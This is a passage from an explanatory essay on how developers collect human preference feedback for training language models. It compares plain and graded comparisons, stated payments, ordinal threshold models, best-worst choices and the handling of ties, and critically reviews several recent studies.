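| Which is better? | "The first" | an order of answers to one prompt | raises the first answer's score relative to the second's |
| How much better? | "Much better" | an order of improvements, if she uses the grades in the same way for every pair | usually ignores the grade, sometimes gives strong preferences more influence |
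| What score, from 1 to 5? | "5 and 1" | an order with ties, and distances only if her steps are equal | often nothing, or turns the scores into pairs |
| What is the improvement worth? | "$6" | ratios between improvements, if each dollar is worth the same to her | fits the gap between the two scores to the payment |

### Why developers ask for comparisons

The usual reference for training on comparisons is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017). In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) summarize why Christiano's team and other researchers avoided asking for numbers. People find it hard to say how good something is, even on a scale with few steps. Their numbers are noisy, and different people use the same numbers differently. These are good reasons to distrust scores, but comparisons may still leave out information a developer needs.

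Comparisons are still the norm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to their simplicity and their natural fit with probabilistic models of choice. It also warns that an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong. None of the four questions will reveal the safe dose if the annotator doesn't know it.

In *Lecture 8* of an online course on training with human feedback, Lambert describes the formats in current use. Chatbot Arena lets people declare a tie, some products collect only a thumbs up or down, and image generators often have people pick from several pictures. Many developers ask for graded comparisons. A common five-point version runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used eight points and no tie, so someone who saw no difference still had to favor one response.

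According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces these answers to a chosen and a rejected response, and stores any ratings separately. A slight preference on the eight-point scale therefore counts as much as the strongest one, and developers mostly don't use the information about preference strength that they already pay for.

### Why average reward requires trade-offs

Strength of preference matters because developers train one model to answer every prompt, and a change that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model by direct preference optimization. The model's overall fit to people's choices improved, but its fit got worse on 27 per cent of the comparisons.

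To choose between such changes, the developer needs preferences between whole models. Suppose a model *π* gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability *π*(*y*|*x*). If the developer's preferences between models satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, we can represent them by a total reward:

*U*(*π*) = Σ*x* Σ*y* *π*(*y*|*x*) *r*(*x*, *y*).

Dividing this total by the number of prompts gives the average reward that developers usually maximize. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that the only freedom left in choosing the rewards is to replace *r*(*x*, *y*) with *a* × *r*(*x*, *y*) + *b*(*x*), where *a* is positive and the same for every prompt, and *b* may differ between prompts.

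Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine those constants *b*(*x*), which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. But the constants don't affect a developer's choice between whole models, because every model has to answer every prompt and each constant adds the same amount to every model's total. The rewards for different prompts still need a common unit, though not a common zero.

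In Whitfill and Slocum's main example, model A avoids a dangerous medical error that model B makes, while model B has slightly better spelling and style on two other prompts. The second developer in this table is an addition, who cares much less about the medical prompt:

| Prompt | Better answer | Size of the improvement, first developer | Size of the improvement, second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
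| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.3 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Preferred model overall | | A, by 99.6 | B, by 0.1 |

Both developers would give the same answers if we asked them which response is better on each prompt. A training algorithm that receives only those answers must treat both developers alike, so it will choose the wrong model for one of them. This proves the theorem that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons of this kind can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

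Whitfill and Slocum conclude that alignment needs cardinal feedback, but their proof supports a slightly different conclusion, that it needs feedback comparing improvements on different prompts. The proof would still work if the two developers agreed about every gamble between answers to the same prompt. So a perfect interval scale for each prompt separately would not be enough, because nothing would connect the unit for medical questions to the unit for spelling. But one ordinal question across prompts would distinguish these two developers: "Would you rather correct the medical error or make both of the other improvements?"

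The theorem also assumes that choices contain no noise. If annotators sometimes choose the worse answer, a Bradley-Terry model can use how often they do so to estimate how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum reply that the model would give about the same estimate for correcting a spelling mistake as for correcting dangerous medical advice, because nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases. The extra dollar on the trip to Paris is a less serious example of the same problem.

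### What an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. At any higher price, they should prefer to keep the money and accept the worse answer. If the payment is *w*, training looks for rewards that minimize the sum of

(*r*(*x*, better) − *r*(*x*, worse) − *w*)².

A correction worth $6 should then produce a gap 60 times as large as one worth 10 cents. This method would find the developer's most preferred model if it had payments for every possible pair of answers. That second theorem assumes the payments are accurate and utility is linear in money, so that $5 is worth five times as much as $1.

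They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five labelers, some undergraduates and others experienced freelancers. The prompts and answers came from Chatbot Arena and from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Labelers reported that naming a payment made each item take roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. This figure is anecdotal, but the extra time would have to be far greater to make the method impractical.

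The published examples seem sensible. One labeler gave a value of 6.34 to replacing the text "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error, with a proper answer about data structures. A more formal and informative explanation of the phrase "nuclear family" got only 0.13. Few people would dispute that order, but the first example is so extreme that a grade of "much better" would have captured it equally well.

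A stronger check is whether the payments are predictable. Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on payments and another on plain choices, then compared each model's reward gaps with payments that neither had seen. The model trained on payments had a 56 per cent lower squared error. If labelers had named amounts at random, training on them shouldn't have helped, so the payments contain information that plain choices don't.

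But the comparison favours the first model, because its training minimized the same kind of error against the same kind of answer. The result would look similar if labelers consistently named larger sums for longer answers, whatever the length was worth to them. It shows that the payments labelers name can help predict other payments, but we need other evidence that they measure how much an improvement matters.

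Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model must be wrong because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of one pair. Their distribution pools thousands of different pairs, so its shape depends on how many close and lopsided pairs the dataset includes.

### Whether payments lead to better models

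The best test used choices between whole models. Whitfill and Slocum constructed pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could judge each pair as a whole. Labelers also compared the answers on each prompt and named their payments. Training on payments favoured the model that the labeler preferred in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, and training on plain choices did so in 83.3 per cent. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. In these, training on payments was right 91.7 per cent of the time and training on choices 33.3 per cent. (The figures add up to more than 100 because either model counts as right when the labeler is indifferent.)

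This is evidence that payments can settle trade-offs, because success was judged against a choice rather than another payment. Plain choices were also usually good enough. But Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect. The same people also gave both the payments and the overall verdicts, so some may have reached their verdicts by adding up their own payments.

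In a second experiment, they simulated the annotators with a reward model. Training on the exact gaps between its scores produced a 50 per cent higher average reward than training only on which score was higher, and did better after 2,000 steps than the other method after 14,000. They infer that collecting payments would be worthwhile even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. That inference holds only if human payments are about as accurate as the simulated ones, which contained no noise.

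The third experiment trained a small language model on the human data:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, giving more weight to larger payments | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
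| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

We would expect this pattern if payments shift training towards important improvements at the expense of style. However, both models did little better than chance in the first row. The size of the advantage also depended heavily on the penalty for departing from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the figures in the first row became 50 and 65 per cent, and with a stronger one, both fell to 34 per cent. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55 per cent more wins, but the model still lost about 94 per cent of the time.

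### What a stated payment leaves uncertain

Nobody in these experiments paid for an answer. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review which found that real and hypothetical payments usually don't differ greatly, but its studies concern things people could buy. A labeler who reads about a painkiller has no use for the correct dose, so she has to imagine what it would be worth to someone who needs it, or to the developer.

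It is reasonable to assume that value is linear in money for one person and small sums. The assumption is less safe for a dangerous error, because a person's budget limits what she can pay to avoid serious harm. The prices people name may also conflict with their choices, as with gambles, and may rise too little with quantity, as with DVDs. If a labeler would pay $5 to correct one error but only $8 to correct two equally bad ones, adding her payments for each error would give $10 and overstate what correcting both is worth to her.

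Whitfill and Slocum make five labelers comparable by dividing each person's payments by the standard deviation of those payments, which can distort the combined results. The division doesn't matter for one labeler, because changing the unit of all her payments doesn't affect the order of the models. But each training item came from only one labeler. If one of them happened to see mostly trivial differences, dividing by her small standard deviation would inflate those differences relative to the serious ones someone else judged.

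The data are also less uniform than the term "willingness to pay" implies. For some items, labelers compared the improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of naming a sum of money. They also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which may have encouraged them to guess a typical answer. On a small set of shared items, agreement between labelers was still only about 67 per cent.

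A fixed budget, which Whitfill and Slocum suggest for future work, would address part of this. If a labeler has $20 to spend on 50 improvements, spending more on spelling leaves her less for medical accuracy. Her payments would then reflect the trade-offs required in training, even if the money were imaginary.

### Treating grades as ordered categories

Graded comparisons are a cheaper way to learn how strong preferences are, but grades such as "much better" aren't numbers, so developers who use them have usually picked the numbers by hand. When Meta's researchers trained Llama 2, they tried requiring the winner's score to lead by 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on the grade. Other developers have counted the strongest preferences three times as heavily as the weakest, or treated the top grade as if 95 per cent of people would choose the winner. Each method assumes how far apart the grades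 are, which the annotators were never asked.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate the steps from the data instead. Their model computes the gap *s* between the two answers' rewards and compares it with a series of thresholds *ζ*. The probability that an annotator's answer is at or below grade *k* is

1/(1 + e^(*s* − *ζ*k)).

Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the observed grades as probable as possible. With a single threshold at zero, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

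Suppose there are five possible answers, and the thresholds between them are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The table shows the predicted answers when A's reward is 1 or 3 points higher than B's.

| Annotator's answer | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| B much better | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| B slightly better | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| About the same | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| A slightly better | 35.4% | 19.3% |
| A much better | 26.9% | 73.1% |

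If annotators used "much better" more freely, training could lower the outer threshold from 2 to 1.5 without changing any reward. The thresholds in this example are symmetric, so "A much better" requires as large a gap as "B much better". This symmetry corresponds to the reversal condition in the theory of difference measurement. The symmetric version usually did better than one without this restriction.

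The method uses only the order of the grades, but the distances it produces depend on the assumed shape of the noise, as Bradley-Terry distances do. The data don't always fix the unit of distance either. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the rewards put every training pair in the right category, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always improves the fit. They add a penalty on large thresholds to stop this, so the penalty helps determine the size of the rewards.

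The results are good but less consistent than Afsharrad and colleagues suggest. They trained three language models on two sets of graded comparisons and tested them on two benchmarks, which gives 12 averages. The symmetric version beat all three of the older methods in seven of these. On one test set with seven grades, it predicted the exact grade 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one grade 72.5 per cent of the time. Fitting thresholds to older reward models after training reached at most 16.1 and 48.7 per cent. (A figure of about 85 per cent within one grade, which they also give, comes from validation data.)

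They also report that when the new model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between its rewards was 87 per cent smaller than for a standard Bradley-Terry model. This comparison is hard to interpret because the two models' rewards don't share a unit. Dividing all of a model's rewards by ten would shrink the gaps by 90 per cent without correcting any errors. The number of errors doesn't depend on the unit, and it fell from 433 to 282.

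Grades also provide some of the information that Whitfill and Slocum's theorem requires. If "much better" means the same for every prompt, grades make improvements on different prompts roughly comparable. But the top grade has no upper limit. In the example, almost every annotator would answer "much better" for a gap of 10 or a gap of 100, so a fatal dose might get the same grade as a missing answer about data structures.

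### Comparing pairs or scoring one item at a time

To test whether comparisons are more reliable than scores, researchers need the same people to judge the same things both ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues did this with 150 Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026). Fifteen specialists, five for each category of painting, first scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared about half of all possible pairs, with ties allowed.

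| Measure | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the experts' rankings (Kendall's *W*, where 1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| All five experts agree about a pair | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Agreement about pairs, corrected for chance (Fleiss' *κ*) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Total time | about 108 hours | about 7 hours |

The experts used the numbers differently, although they had all seen reference paintings for the score levels. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. One gave a 1 or a 5 10 per cent of the time, and another did so 81 per cent of the time. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't require a shared scale.

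The first row of the table makes comparisons look better than they are, because each expert judged a painting in about 24 pairs but scored it only once. The second and third rows are fairer, because Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into verdicts on the same pairs. Comparisons still did better, though by less on the chance-corrected measure. The experts may also have benefited from having seen all the paintings before.

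Comparisons took about 15 times as long as scores, so a developer with a fixed budget could collect scores from many more people. When Zhao and colleagues used only some of the five experts, one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' scores had a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' scores, and took roughly a fifth as long as one expert's comparisons. These correlations are with different final rankings, but they make it doubtful that comparing hundreds of pairs is always the best use of an expert's time.

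Zhao and colleagues recommend combining the methods. Comparisons determine the order, and a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on connect that order to the 1–5 scale. Two procedures for doing this gave nearly identical results. However, both spaced the anchors for scores 2, 3 and 4 equally, so their agreement can't show that the steps between scores are equal.

In a **best-worst choice**, an annotator sees several items and picks the best and the worst. With four items, these two picks give the order of five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used 718 such judgments to score sentences by how intense their praise was. An item's score is usually the share of its appearances in which it was picked as best minus the share in which it was picked as worst. An item picked as best in six of ten sets and as worst in one would score 0.5.

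*Sycophantic Praise* cites earlier work in which this method gave more consistent results than ratings. It measured intensity of praise, though, not which sentences people preferred. Each answer is also only ordinal, and the final score, like an average win rate, depends on which other items appeared in the sets.

Developers sometimes create a similar format by taking several answers to one prompt and pairing the best with the worst, or with another chosen at random. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses what reward a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs. Best-against-worst pairs leave out the answers in between, so they contain no direct comparisons between average answers.

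### Slight preferences and ties

People's grades seem to carry some information about how stable their choices are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases they had first graded "much better" (73.9 per cent), and in 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better" (58.6 per cent).

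The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few answers it could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" answers, which left 291 of 673 pairs with a preference. This gives cleaner data but removes the cases most needed to teach an assistant which details people care about slightly. A model that treats grades as ordered categories could keep the weak preferences without treating them as strong ones.

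In the painting experiment, the share of comparisons that each expert called a tie ranged from zero to 25.7 per cent. Experts with more ties agreed less with the consensus, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that these experts were overlooking real differences. They may have been, but an expert who sees no difference reports that judgement more accurately by calling a tie than by guessing.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimated each annotator's reliability and the most likely correct judgement for each pair. They assumed that every pair has a true preference or a true tie, and that each annotator reports it with a certain pattern of errors. Simply pooling the annotators' votes gave ties in about 12 per cent of comparisons in two datasets. Allowing for reliability raised this to 29.0 per cent in one and 31.9 per cent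 in the other.

This suggests that many apparent majorities reflect little more than noise, although the estimate depends on there being one true answer. Someone with unusual but stable tastes would look unreliable in this model. For the second dataset, Huang and colleagues also didn't know which annotator had given which judgment, so they used each judgment's position in the list instead. They dropped the ties before training because their methods require a winner. Models trained this way usually did better on benchmarks, but their training data didn't directly show that people had found nearly a third of the pairs equally good.

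Dropping ties isn't necessary. Zhao and colleagues used a 1970 extension of Bradley-Terry by Roger Davidson, in which the probability of a tie is

*ν*√(*π*A*π*B)/(*π*A + *π*B + *ν*√(*π*A*π*B)).

The number *ν* reflects how readily people declare ties. A tie is evidence that two scores are close. If *ν* is 1, for example, two equally good options tie a third of the time, while options with odds of 9 to 1 tie about 23 per cent of the time (3/13).

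That conclusion is right only if the annotator meant that the options were equally good. Afsharrad and colleagues define the middle category to include both answers that are about equal and cases where the annotator is unsure. Huang and colleagues also say that a tie may express indifference or uncertainty. Someone who can't weigh a kind answer against a frank one has to use the same button. None of these datasets has a separate choice for "I can't compare these", so we can't tell from them how often annotators meant that.

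### Which question for which use

**For picking the best answer to one prompt**, a plain comparison with a tie option is enough. Only the order matters, so asking for a payment would take more time without changing the choice. With many candidates, best-worst choices should find the top ones in fewer screens. Scores are useful for quickly removing bad candidates, but they produce too many ties to separate good ones.

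**For training on many prompts**, developers need answers that let them compare the sizes of improvements on different prompts. Graded comparisons are the most practical starting point, because many developers already collect them and can fit the thresholds between grades instead of inventing step sizes. They could then collect payments for a small sample to see how much improvements within the top grade vary. If "much better" covers payments from $1 to $100, that grade needs to be split. Developers could also show annotators two pairs at once and ask which improvement matters more. This requires no money or numbers and addresses the theorem directly, but researchers would still have to test whether people answer consistently.

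**To record incomparability**, annotators need separate buttons for "equally good", "not sure" and "can't compare", and a place to say which considerations conflict. A developer can check a "can't compare" answer by noticeably improving one option twice, as with the museum job and its two raises. Suppose an annotator can't choose between a frank reply and a gentle one to someone whose business is failing. The developer makes the gentle reply clearer, then adds useful advice. If she considers each change a real improvement but still can't rank any of the three versions against the frank reply, recording a tie would misrepresent her judgment. The developer should leave her answer out of the data that set the scores, and could use it to train the assistant to ask users which kind of reply they want.
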